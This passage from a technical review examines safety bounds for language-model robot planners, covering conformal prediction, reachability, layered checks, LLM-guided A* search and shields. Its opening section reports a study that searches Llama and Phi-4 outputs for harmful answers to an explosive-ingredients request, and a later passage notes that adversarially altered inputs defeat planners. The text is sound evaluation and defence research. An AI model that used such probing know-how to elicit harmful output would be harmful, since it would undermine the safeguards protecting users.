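A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a developer can repeat a prompt and count the bad answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this for harmful requests, using an automatic "safety oracle" to label each answer harmful or harmless. In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. No answer was harmful, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of harm ran from 0 to 5.2%. For a similar request to Phi-4, the interval ran from 0 to 26.4%, a width that corresponds to only about 12 answers.

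To find a lower bound above zero, Nazeri and colleagues search the model's possible answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. By the oracle's definition, an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. When the search finds that an answer has become harmful, it adds the probability of that branch to a running total and moves on to other branches. The total includes only harmful answers, so it never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the search has explored only a small part of the tree.

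The search decides where to look by comparing the model's internal activity with a direction that separates 64 harmful sample answers from 64 harmless ones. The bound is still valid if the direction is poor, though it is weaker. With the same limit of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4. Ordinary sampling could need millions of answers to find a harmful one from Llama, and trillions from Phi-4.

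A lower bound on the rate of harmful answers can refute a claim of safety but can't certify one. If a supplier says that Llama gives a harmful answer to this request less than once in 10 million attempts, the bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ disproves the claim with no statistical uncertainty. But the unexplored branches might contain many more harmful answers, so these results are consistent with a true rate of one in two million or one in twenty. At the lowest randomness setting, the search of Phi-4 found no harmful answers and returned a bound of zero, which is no evidence that the model is safe.

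Nazeri and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the harmful answers they found rule out certifying the model. That is true if the standard is zero harm, but a bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ is compatible with a limit of one in a trillion. Any errors the oracle makes also carry over to the bounds. In three of the four experiments, the oracle was a list of three terms, so an answer that named one of them in a warning would count as harmful.

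The method would suit a planner that writes waypoints. The oracle could be a program that checks each leg of the route against the no-fly zones, since a route that has crossed one cannot become valid later. The same tree would also give an upper bound equal to one minus the total probability of the complete, valid routes found, though the paper does not compute it. For KnowNo's multiple-choice question, the tree has only five branches, so a developer can calculate the probability of a wrong letter exactly. But each prompt covers only one scenario, and Nazeri and colleagues leave bounds over many prompts to future work.

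### Extreme cases with little probability

After 3,000 clean runs, a developer can say that at most 0.1% of runs fail. The bound does not limit how badly they fail. A failing robot might miss its track by a centimetre or drive across the road.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study this problem for reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the states a robot could be in after a given time. A common way to estimate it is to simulate the robot from many random starting states and draw a region around the endpoints. The usual guarantee is that, with high confidence, the robot has at most a small probability of ending outside the region. If a narrow group of starting states sends the robot far to one side, the region can leave out all of that group's endpoints and still satisfy the guarantee.

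Three conditions let us extend a result about sampled endpoints to every reachable endpoint. First, the set of starting states must have no thin spikes, so that a ball of some fixed size fits inside it around or beside every point. Second, the sampling must give every part of that set at least a minimum density. Third, over a time T, the distance between two trajectories may grow by a factor of at most e^(LT), where L is a known constant. Each sample then has at least a minimum probability of ending near any given reachable endpoint. With enough samples, we can therefore have high confidence that every reachable endpoint lies within a distance r of a sampled one. When this holds and all the sampled endpoints are more than r from an obstacle, no reachable endpoint touches it.

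The number of samples grows roughly as (e^(LT) · R/r)^d, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set and d is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state. Liu and colleagues prove that no method using independent samples can avoid this growth. The table applies their formulas to uniform sampling with R/r = 10, LT = 1 and 95% confidence.

| Quantities in the state | Samples needed in the worst case | Samples that are always enough |
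|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 163,000 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 58 trillion |

Describing the state of a car on a flat road already takes four numbers, two for position and one each for heading and speed. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, steering the samples towards extreme endpoints reduced the error, but accuracy still got worse as the number of joints increased.

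A language-model planner is likely to violate the third condition. A small change in the prompt can change the planner's answer, so two nearly identical scenarios can lead to very different paths. A run without failure in one scenario is then only weak evidence that the other is safe. The conditions are more plausible for the robot's motion after the planner has chosen a command. Reachability analysis of that motion can also use a model of the robot instead of samples.

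## What the bounds take for granted: unchanged conditions, correct perception and working controls

A bound from 3,000 failure-free test runs or 400 calibration errands holds only for new cases from the same source, and that source can change while the robot is in use.

Suppose a hospital robot has a coverage target of 90%. In 95% of its errands the wards are in their usual places, and the prediction set contains the correct action 93% of the time. In the other 5%, a ward has moved temporarily. The language model then gives little confidence to the correct action, and coverage is only 33%. Overall coverage is

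0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.90,

exactly on target. Then building work starts, and errands to relocated wards rise to 40% of the total. Coverage falls to

0.60 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.69.

The model and the threshold are the same as before, and so is the coverage for each kind of errand.

The hospital may be slow to notice that the sets miss the correct option more often than expected. When a set contains several options, the helper's answer shows whether the correct one was among them. When it contains only one, the robot acts, and a mistake stays hidden unless somebody complains. Staff could instead check a random sample of errands. In a sample of 100, they would find about 31 misses rather than the expected 10.

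### New models, new habits and deliberate choices

An update to a commercial language model can lower coverage even if it makes the model more accurate. For example, a planner might keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.35. The old model gives the correct option 0.40 and a wrong one 0.55, so the planner keeps both and a person picks the right one. The new model spreads its confidence more widely and gives the correct option 0.32 and three wrong ones 0.20 each. Its first choice is now right, but no option reaches 0.35, so the planner keeps none. A developer can watch for silent updates by sending the same few dozen prompts every day and comparing the confidences. If they change by more than their usual fluctuations, the developer should calibrate again.

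Users change too, partly because of the robot. Ren and colleagues imagine a household robot that collects its own calibration set by asking its owner what they meant by each request. People asked to explain every request may start to speak more precisely, then return to vague requests like "put the bowl away" once the questions stop. The calibration requests would then be clearer than the later ones. Owners who have watched the robot succeed for months may also give it harder tasks.

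Exchangeability no longer holds when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make the planner fail. Those inputs come from a different source than the calibration scenarios, so the failure rate on them can be as high as 100%, however good the calibration was. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12% of ordinary requests outside their domain and 71% of those that testers had deliberately altered.

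### Reweighting when the new mix is known

If the hospital knows the new mix of errands, it can keep its old calibration set and reweight the cases. Each case's weight is the new share of its kind of errand divided by the old share, which gives 0.40/0.05 = 8 for errands to relocated wards and 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63 for the rest. The errand the robot is about to plan is weighted the same way and given an infinite score, because nobody knows its real score yet. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight. With this looser threshold, coverage might be 98% for ordinary errands and 78% for errands to relocated wards, which averages 90% in the new mix.

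The correction makes the calibration set less informative. Only about 20 of the 400 errands went to relocated wards, and those 20 now carry 40% of the weight. The usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of about 112. A larger shift can force the planner to keep every option. If a kind of errand rises from 1% to 45% of the total, a single new errand of that kind carries just over 10% of the weight, which makes the threshold infinite.

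Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of errands has changed. If doctors start using "the lab" to mean a different room, the old labels for that phrase become wrong, and reweighting can't correct them. If a kind of errand never occurred in calibration, there are no cases to reweight. The weights must also be right. If relocated wards make up 60% of errands instead of the assumed 40%, coverage in the example is 86%.

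### Allowing for a shift of limited size

When the new distribution is unknown but there is reason to think it is close to the old one, robust conformal prediction loosens the threshold enough for the worst shift within a stated limit. One way to state the limit is as a total variation distance r, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Coverage is the probability of an event, so it can fall by at most r. For 90% coverage with r = 0.05, the developer calibrates for 95% and takes the 381st of 400 scores instead of the 361st. If r is 0.10 or more, the planner has to keep every option. The building work lowered coverage by 21 percentage points, so its r is well above 0.10.

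Another way is to limit how far each score can move. If no score rises by more than ε, adding ε to the threshold preserves the bound. For example, if an updated model's confidence in a correct option is never more than 0.05 below the old model's, the planner can lower its confidence cutoff from 0.35 to 0.30 and keep the old calibration. It is hard to know, however, that 0.05 is enough.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to driving among other road users. It starts from a 2023 method by Lindemann and colleagues, which draws a region around each predicted position of a road user and plans a path for the car outside the regions. Each calibration case is a whole drive, and its score is the largest prediction error for any road user at any time, after dividing each error by a typical error for that kind of prediction. If the threshold is 2 and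 the typical errors are 20 cm one second ahead and 60 cm three seconds ahead, the regions have radii of 40 cm and 1.2 metres. With a 90% target, all road users stay inside all their regions throughout at least 90% of drives. A car that stays outside the regions has no collision in those drives, provided it can always find such a path.

The radii are right only if people move as they did in the calibration drives. In Rahaman and colleagues' simulation, a car shares a two-lane corridor with two other road users, whose destinations differ across ten environments. The system measures how fast these two move sideways. A generative model, trained on five of the environments, then produces artificial calibration scores for that speed, and the system adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real scores.

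With a fixed calibration set, the car often violated its safety limits when it followed its first plan to the end. Artificial scores without the margin also led to violations. With the margin, coverage met the 90% target and the car was almost always safe in all ten environments, including the five the generative model had not seen. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the regions are the right size.

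Rahaman and colleagues calculate the margin in two ways. The first compares artificial scores with real ones from the new conditions, or from the most similar conditions on record, so it still requires some data. The second uses a theoretical bound on the generative model's error. This argument has a gap, because the theory limits the root-mean-square difference between the scores, whereas the margin has to cover the largest difference. If 1% of the scores rise by 1 and the rest don't change, the root-mean-square difference is 0.1, but a margin of 0.1 does not cover that 1%. However, a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 does mean that at most (0.1/0.5)² = 4% of scores can rise by more than 0.5, so the developer can still use the theory validly by adding 0.5 to the threshold and calibrating for 94% instead of 90%.

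The method also slows planning, from about 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second when it generates 500 to 1,000 artificial scores. Rahaman and colleagues consider that fast enough for real-time use, but each step of their simulation lasts only an eighth of a second. They leave for future work cases where other road users react to the car, such as pedestrians who stop to let it pass.

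### Adjusting the threshold during use

A planner that learns the correct answer after each decision can correct its own threshold. It starts with a working error level equal to the target α and updates it by the rule

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set omitted the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.1 points.

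At a level of zero or below, the set includes every option and cannot miss, so the level never falls below −γ. Adding up all the changes over T decisions gives

share of misses ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γT) = 0.10 + 11/T.

At most 11.1% of the first 1,000 decisions can be misses. This bound holds for any sequence of scenarios, even one chosen to make the planner fail, so it does not require exchangeability.

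However, the bound does not limit the probability of a miss on the next decision. All 111 permitted misses could occur in the days after the building work starts, or on errands to one ward. Rahaman and colleagues avoid online adjustment because an acceptable long-run average does not keep a car safe at a particular moment.

The rule also depends on feedback. It suits traffic forecasting because a car soon detects where a cyclist went, but a household robot that acts on a single-option set often gets no feedback on whether that option was right.

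### Why no method covers every single scenario

A person who asks the robot to heat the soup would like a bound that holds for that request in that kitchen. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) cites a proof that no method can give such a bound from a finite dataset unless its prediction regions are trivially large.

A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every individual scenario, whatever the distribution, would have to include almost every option in its prediction set, because the calibration set almost certainly contains no exact copy of the request. Two distributions might differ only in one scenario, where the correct answer is the plastic bowl under one and the glass bowl under the other. Both would almost certainly produce the same calibration set, so the method would build the same prediction set for that scenario.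 To meet the guarantee under both distributions, the set must contain each bowl with 90% probability. The same argument applies to every other option, so with five options the set must contain 4.5 of them on average, which is no better than including each one at random with 90% probability.

Similar scenarios usually have similar answers. A method can use this, but it then depends on an assumption about how similar they are. Conformal prediction was attractive because it needed no such assumption.

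A workable compromise is to group scenarios using only information the robot has before it acts, and to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Coverage then reaches the target within every group, but it is still an average over that group's scenarios.

Marques and Berenson use groups to predict a robot's movement. Their simulated robot crosses normal floor, which its motion model describes well, and slippery floor, where it gains momentum faster than the model predicts. The prediction region should contain the robot's true position and velocity one step later with 90% probability. The table gives the range over four maps. A region volume of 1 is the smallest that would achieve 90% with the same predicted centre and shape.

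| Calibration | Data from the test map | Coverage, normal floor (%) | Coverage, slippery floor (%) | Median volume, normal floor | Median volume, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.9–90.0 | 6.4 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.02 |
| One threshold for everything | Yes | 100 | 61.8–71.6 | 40.5–53.3 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Groups by location, speed and command | Yes | 90.6–91.4 | 93.4–93.9 | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
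| Groups by camera view, speed and command | No | 90.5–91.2 | 91.0–93.8 | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

With the single threshold, the regions are at least 40 times larger than necessary on normal floor, and on slippery floor they miss the robot's true state about a third of the time. Both versions with groups reach the target everywhere. Grouping by location requires the robot to drive around each new map first, whereas grouping by camera view let Marques and Berenson calibrate on three maps and test on the fourth, assuming that ice is equally slippery wherever it occurs.

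Calibrating separately for each group of scenarios also protects against a change in the mix of scenarios. If coverage is at least 90% in every group, it is at least 90% in any mixture of the groups. The hospital could calibrate separately for relocated wards without knowing how common they had become.

But it would have only 20 cases for setting that threshold. Even with ten equal groups of 40, each group's true coverage would vary by about 4.6 percentage points between calibration sets, compared with 1.5 points for a single set of 400. Marques and Berenson had between 176,000 and 242,000 recorded movements for each test map. They used 70% of them to find the groups and the rest to set the thresholds, because groups chosen on the same cases would fit chance patterns in those cases. Collecting that much data is feasible with a simulator, but not when people have to label each mission.

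The guarantee covers one step. To plan further ahead, the robot has to reconstruct from its map what the camera would see later. Marques and Berenson make no claim about these later steps because the reconstructed views may differ from the real ones.

### Errors in what the robot sees and does

A robot that mistakes ice for dry floor uses the wrong group's threshold. Marques and Berenson rule this out by assuming perfect perception, and the language-model planners make similar assumptions. KnowNo's text prompt has to describe everything relevant. HERACLEs, the temporal-logic planner of Wang and colleagues, needs the location and label of every object in advance, and discovers only the layout of obstacles and the state of containers, such as whether a fridge is open, along the way. S-ATLAS makes the same assumptions for a team of robots, and all three planners assume that the robots' skills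 work.

If the camera software overlooks the plastic bowl on the counter, the prompt mentions only the metal bowl. The language model assigns that bowl high confidence, and the prediction set contains nothing else. The robot then puts the metal bowl in the microwave, which was a reasonable choice given the prompt's false description of the counter.

The calibration set determines whether the bound allows for this mistake. If developers wrote the calibration prompts from perfect lists of objects, the scores are too low for a robot that relies on a camera. They could instead run the camera software on every calibration scene and have a person who can see the counter mark the correct answer. In this scene the correct answer would be "an option not listed here", and the threshold would reflect how much confidence the model gives that option when the camera has missed something. The robot would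 probably ask for help more often, but the bound would include perception errors, as long as the lighting and clutter stayed similar.

To help a robot avoid obstacles, a developer can calibrate a safety margin. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, gave a conventional path planner faulty sensors. The laser scanner missed glass 18.8% of the time, other objects hid 57.5% of the obstacles, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifted by about half a metre. In a map of narrow passages, the planner succeeded in 72.0% of runs without a calibrated margin and in 85.2% with a fixed one. Across all the maps, the fixed margin gave 87.8% success and made paths 12.2% longer. A small neural network that widened the margin near doorways and narrowed it in open space gave 91.5% success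 and made paths 4.5% longer.

Kumar and colleagues calibrate on single waypoints, and the paths in the two office maps had between about 35 and 90 of them, so these success rates do not bound the probability that a whole path fails. A margin also works poorly against some of these faults. For example, keeping 35 cm from every known obstacle does not help with a glass door that is missing from the map.

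Skills can fail even when perception is correct. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists distribution shift and compounding errors among the reasons skills that worked in training fail in use. The dissertation develops monitors that check for inconsistent movements and a lack of progress, and planners that choose the sequence of skills with the highest estimated probability of success. Such an estimate can help a robot avoid a difficult grasp, but it is not a bound unless someone calibrates it or tests the result.

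### Adding up the failures of several components

A developer with a separate bound for each component can combine them with the union bound. Suppose each of these conditions holds in at least 95% of missions: the language model chooses the right actions, the detector finds every obstacle, other people stay inside their predicted regions, and the skills work. Then all four hold in the same mission at least 80% of the time. If each bound holds with 99% confidence, the combined bound holds with at least 96% confidence.

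A 95% overall guarantee would require each of the four components to fail in at most 1.25% of missions. With only 400 calibration cases for each, the thresholds would be very loose.

Each component's bound must also hold in the situations that the other components create. If the developer tested the detector on routes down the middle of corridors, but the language model tends to choose shortcuts between chairs, the detector's 95% guarantee is based on pictures unlike those it will receive. The enlarged boxes of Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem because their calibration does not depend on the route.

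Conditional probabilities give an exact result in place of a bound:

P(A, B and C all hold) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This formula does not require independence, but the developer must measure the second factor using only missions in which A held, and the third using only missions in which both A and B held.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate these calculations with a care-home robot. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A user layer checks that the plan fits the request and the rules, and is right with probability 0.95. An operational layer checks that the robot is in conditions it is approved for (0.90). A functional layer prevents collisions and excessive force (0.92). In this assume-guarantee design, each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The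 three figures are illustrative and do not come from tests of such a robot.

| Calculation | Extra information | Probability that all three layers work |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | None | At least 0.770 |
| Simple product | Failures are independent | 0.787 |
| Pairwise formula | Each pair fails together in 2% of missions | 0.830 |
| Full count of overlaps | Same, and all three fail together in 0.4% | 0.826 |
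| Conditional product | 0.94 for the second layer and 0.96 for the third, given success so far | 0.857 |

The three figures alone are compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 77% to 90%. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23% if no two failures coincide. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 10% of missions. Shared causes of failure therefore help when every layer in a chain has to work, but do harm when one layer is a backup for another. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%, but if they use the same language model, they may both miss the same 10%.

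Bensalem and colleagues present the pairwise formula as a lower bound, but its result in the table is higher than the exact value of 0.826. The formula gives an upper bound because adding back all three overlaps counts missions in which all three layers fail as successes. A valid lower bound from the same information adds back only two of the overlaps and gives 0.81.

Bensalem and colleagues also call the last two rows exact, but the two rows cannot describe the same robot. If the second layer works in 94% of the missions in which the first one does, both work in 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of missions. With success rates of 95% and 90%, the two layers must then fail together in 4.3% of missions, whereas the full count uses 2%. The advantage of the conditional product over the simple one thus comes from more optimistic inputs. Bensalem and colleagues do say that only measurements can show whether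 the first layer makes the later ones more reliable.

### Does a safe agent need three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that any adequate design needs at least three separately certified layers. Their argument rests on when information becomes available. The request and the rules are known before the robot looks around, the state of the building only after it has looked, and the robot's exact movements only while it moves. They require each of these three kinds of information to be checked at its own stage.

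The requirements already contain much of the conclusion. If someone proposes a single component that passes all three checks, Bensalem and colleagues count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. No design could then be a counterexample, so the claim is closer to a definition than to an empirical finding about robots.

The first boundary is also in the wrong place for many requests. Whether "put the bowl in the microwave" means the plastic bowl depends on what is on the counter, so no check can settle whether a plan fits the request until the robot has looked. Similarly, in the care-home example, the robot has to observe the residents to know who needs water.

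A developer can bound the failure rate of the whole system without analyzing its layers separately, by counting failures in complete missions and computing a Clopper-Pearson bound. This bound assumes independent trials. A fixed language model meets that assumption on independent missions, even if the same instruction can produce different plans and each step depends on the previous ones, because a whole mission counts as one trial. Bensalem and colleagues object that this randomness and dependence violate the assumption. Their objection applies when the model or the surroundings change during the test.

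Separate failure rates for each layer still help to find out what went wrong. They can show whether to improve the language model or the brakes, which a total of 23 failures in 100 cannot. However, Bensalem and colleagues note that a new language model requires new estimates for the layers and their conditional probabilities, because different plans then reach the later stages.

The argument by Bensalem and colleagues is weakest on movement. They accept that a worst-case calculation can cover a robot's movements before it sets off, but dismiss such calculations as too conservative for practical use. That claim is empirical and depends on the robot and its surroundings. It is false for the 60 cm delivery robot, because the limit on how far it can stray is enough to work out in advance which bridges are safe.

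## Worst-case guarantees from search, reachability analysis and shields

The delivery robot stays on every bridge it enters because a width check can overrule any route the language model proposes. Designers can guard against other errors in the same way, by having an ordinary program with a provable property decide which of the model's proposals the robot may carry out. If the program never allows a particular violation, no number of bad proposals can cause it.

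Such a guarantee still holds after an update to the language model because the proof depends on a map, a limit on how much the robot's movements vary, or a written rule rather than on the model.

### Hints for a search algorithm

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-A\**, have a language model suggest waypoints and leave the route itself to A*. Ordinary A* scores each square s as g(s) + h(s), the distance covered plus the estimated distance left, and tries the lowest scores first. LLM-A* adds the distance to the current waypoint t:

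f(s) = g(s) + h(s) + distance(s, t).

The search therefore examines squares near the waypoint first. When it reaches the waypoint, the software switches to the next one and recalculates the scores. The last waypoint is the goal.

Suppose two corridors connect a robot to a goal six squares to its east. The northern corridor runs one square north, six east and one south, a total of eight moves. The southern one runs two squares south, six east and two north, a total of ten. The language model suggests the south-east corner as a waypoint. If walls are ignored, the first square of the northern corridor is one move from the start, seven from the goal and nine from the waypoint, so it scores 1 + 7 + 9 = 17. No square on the way to the waypoint scores more than 16, so the search follows the southern corridor to the corner. The goal then becomes the target, and the rest of the southern corridor scores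 at most 12, compared with 15 for the northern square. The robot therefore takes the ten-move route. Without the waypoint, A* would have found the eight-move route.

The search never extends a route into a wall on the map, whatever the hint or the scores are, so the robot doesn't hit a wall on either route. In 1,000 test problems, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 wrote a valid route on their own in 8 to 16% of cases, depending on the prompt. LLM-A* found a valid route every time with the same models.

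LLM-A* loses A*'s guarantee of finding the shortest route. That guarantee holds only if the estimate of the remaining distance is never too high, and the extra term can make it too high. About 90% of the LLM-A* routes were still the shortest possible, and the average route was 2.5% longer than the optimum. The results were worse on the larger maps in *A 1000× Faster LLM-enhanced Algorithm For Path Planning in Large-scale Grid Maps* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where LLM-A* routes averaged 7 to 8% longer than the optimum and about 30% were more than 10% longer.

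Whether the planner still finds a route whenever one exists depends on the implementation. Suppose the waypoint is in a sealed room. The pseudocode for LLM-A* describes a single search, which would spend extra time on squares near the room but eventually examine every square the robot can reach, including the goal. Other researchers describe LLM-A* as a chain of searches, from the start to the first waypoint, then to the second, and so on. The first search then fails and the planner returns nothing, even though both corridors are open. *LLM-Advisor* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2025) points out this weakness. In its tests, the chained version with GPT-5.5 produced a valid route on 98% of the easier maps.

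A planner can avoid this failure by falling back on plain search. LLM-Advisor starts from a route that A* found on a coarse grid. GPT-5.5 receives a picture of the terrain with the route drawn on it and may suggest another. A program then checks that the suggestion connects the right endpoints, stays on the map, crosses nothing impassable and has a lower path cost. Otherwise the robot keeps the A* route. The suggestions improved the route on 52% of the easier maps and 45% of the harder ones, and no route got worse. When GPT-5.5 wrote routes for the easier maps without this check, 6% were invalid.

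### Are the hints worth having?

Search can give a worst-case guarantee without a language model, so the model's hints are worth using only if they save time or cost. In LLM-Advisor, the hints achieved on average 35% of the possible saving on the easier maps and 21% on the harder ones. An A* search on the full-resolution map would have achieved all of it. Each hint took about 20 seconds. The method therefore makes sense mainly for operators who cannot replace an existing planner.

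LLM-A*'s savings in search effort are also only somewhat larger than those of an older variant of A* that inflates the estimate h. LLM-A* needed 57% of the operations of plain A* with GPT-3.5's hints and 45% with Llama 3's. The older variant needed 61%, and its routes were only 0.2% longer than the optimum.

Zeng and colleagues report that their improved version is over 1,000 times faster than LLM-A*. On maps of 300 by 300 squares, it took 0.33 seconds and LLM-A* took 439 seconds. But plain A* with the same programming improvements took 1.62 seconds and found the shortest route, so the better hints made the search only about five times faster. These times evidently exclude the wait for the language model's reply, since the total for the smallest maps is a thousandth of a second.

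Hints can slow the search on cluttered maps. In *MMP-A\**, Ha, Ta and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-A* on 200 maze-like maps, where it needed 12% to 92% more operations than plain A*. Their own planner uses a vision-language model to remove bad waypoints and multiplies the extra term in the score by α^k, where k is the number of waypoints already reached and α (here not an error level) is 0.7. With the best pairs of models, this planner needed 81% of the operations of plain A*, and its routes were about 2% over the optimum.

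Ha and colleagues also prove that the estimate is too high by at most α^k · D, where D is the largest distance on the map. Such a limit can bound the length of the route. Suppose the estimate is never more than ε too high. Until the search selects the goal, the queue contains a square on the shortest route with a score of at most the shortest length plus ε. The search selects the goal only when the goal's score is no higher than that, so the route it returns is at most ε longer than the shortest one.

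For D = 200 moves and four waypoints reached, however, ε is 48 moves, which is a very loose bound. The argument also requires the search to re-examine a square when it finds a shorter route there. The published pseudocode skips squares it has already examined, so the bound on route length doesn't strictly apply to it.

The June 2026 variant for network graphs, *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs*, needs a different estimate because a computer network has no straight-line distances. The software chooses 20 landmarks and calculates every node's distance from each of them in advance. If one node is nine links from a landmark and the destination is four links from it, the two must be at least five links apart. The largest such difference across the landmarks serves as h. The search examined 49% fewer nodes when GPT-4.1 was also given these estimates, compared with 15% fewer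 when it was not.

Routes in this variant were on average 0.34 to 0.66 links longer than the shortest, compared with 3.92 for a greedy search that saved about as much effort. The paper leaves bounding the worst-case excess to later work and tests only graphs in which all links have equal weight. If some links are one-way, the landmark estimate can be too high, so even A* without hints might miss the shortest route.

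All these planners guarantee only that the route crosses no obstacle on the map. If somebody has parked a trolley in the southern corridor since the last map update, the route goes through it.

### Danger ratings as a Bayesian cost

A map shows where a welding station is, but not whether anyone is using it today. Amani and Akhavian (2025), in *Digital Twin-Guided Robot Path Planning*, ask GPT-3.5 to use a remark such as "the work zone is busy today" to rate how dangerous each object on a construction site is, from 0 to 1. The planner then gives squares near dangerous objects a higher weight and uses a variant of A* to search for a route with a low total weight.

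The ratings enter through a Beta distribution, the same family that describes coverage in conformal prediction. Each object starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every danger level as equally likely. The software then treats a rating p as the result of N trials, of which Np turned out to be dangerous. The mean of the new distribution is

(1 + Np) / (2 + N),

and the planner multiplies the object's cost by this mean. When the remark said that the work zone was busy, the mean for the workstations was 0.86, and the robot kept at least 48 cm from every obstacle on a route of 7.00 units. When the remark said that the zone was empty, the mean was 0.21, the smallest distance was 14 cm and the route was 5.07 units long.

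The N trials never took place. Suppose the model rates a grinder at 0.9. With N = 5, the distribution has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With N = 100, the mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Both distributions rest on one answer from a language model, and the second looks five times as certain only because the designer chose a larger N.

Asking the model repeatedly would replace the imaginary trials with real answers. Amani and Akhavian repeated their question 100 times for several objects. The ratings averaged 0.22 for chairs, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.41 for walls, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The spread measures how consistently the model answers, not how often a robot that passes a chair causes harm. Measuring that would require counting accidents. A model that gave the same wrong rating 100 times would produce a narrow distribution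 around the wrong value.

Amani and Akhavian argue that their method is no worse than ordinary A* even if the model hallucinates. This holds for collisions with mapped obstacles, which the search still treats as impassable, but wrong ratings can increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. For example, if the model rates a harmless storage unit at 0.9 and wet cement at 0.1, the robot may take a longer route than ordinary A* would and pass closer to the cement.

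Giving a square a high cost also doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid it. As Amani and Akhavian acknowledge, the ratings make no difference when only one corridor leads to the destination. The robot drives past the welding station whether its rating is 0.1 or 0.99. To prevent this, a designer could make squares rated above a certain danger limit impassable, although the search would then sometimes find no route. The robot would never enter a square rated above that limit, but the rating could still be wrong.

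### Reachable sets from recorded movements

A reachable set includes the places a robot could end up if it strays from its planned route. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) compute such sets for robots that receive speed and steering commands from GPT-4o. They calculate the sets from 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space, rather than from a physical model of the robot.

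1. The software fits a linear formula to the recorded steps. The formula predicts the robot's next position and heading from the current ones and the command.
2. It finds the largest amounts by which the recorded steps depart from the formula.
3. It applies the formula to the whole set of states the robot could be in now. It then enlarges the result by the amounts from step 2, by a fixed limit on random noise, and by an allowance for situations that lie between the recorded ones.
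4. It repeats step 3 for each command in the plan and checks whether any of the sets overlaps an obstacle.

The allowance in step 3 is Lδ/2, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the robot's response can change from one situation to another, and δ is the greatest distance between any possible situation and the nearest recorded one.

If a set overlaps an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands in the direction that reduces the overlap and checks them again. If it can't find a safe version within one time step, the robot continues with its last safe plan, which ends in a stop. The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a safe state where it can stay, and at every later step it either has a new safe plan or still has the old one.

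Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a cabinet 100 cm in front of its bumper. The language model proposes three moves of 30 cm and then a stop. The robot's estimate of its position is accurate to 1 cm. Each move can add as much as 4 cm of error, of which 2 cm is noise, 1 cm is for the imperfect formula and 1 cm is for gaps in the data. After three moves, the bumper could be anywhere between 77 and 103 cm from where it started. The software therefore rejects the plan, although the robot would normally stop 10 cm short of the cabinet. If the last move is 25 cm instead, the range is 72 to 98 cm and the software accepts the plan.

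The accepted plan's safety depends on the noise limit being correct. On a wet floor where each move can slip by 5 cm instead of 2, the bumper could reach 107 cm and hit the cabinet.

Hafez and colleagues assume that the noise limit is correct, and recorded data cannot prove that it is. An engineer might set it to the largest error in the 600 recorded steps. If old and new steps are exchangeable, the largest of all 900 errors is equally likely to occur at any step, so a trip of 300 steps has a one in three chance of containing an error above the limit. Few such errors would cause a collision, but the theorem would no longer apply to the trip.

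The allowance for gaps has the same weakness. Recordings can show that the robot's response sometimes changes at least at a certain rate, but not that it never changes faster. They may also be too sparse. The response doesn't depend on position, so the situations differ in heading, speed and turning rate, and 600 steps are only enough for a grid with about eight values of each.

The theorem also assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot detects all of them at once, and that it can brake within a known number of steps. In the simulated house, the robot's laser scanner took 19 readings five degrees apart. At two metres, neighbouring readings are about 17 cm apart, so the scanner could miss a chair leg between them. The software runs the check only when an obstacle is closer than a set distance, so this distance must be longer than the robot could travel, braking included, before the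 next check.

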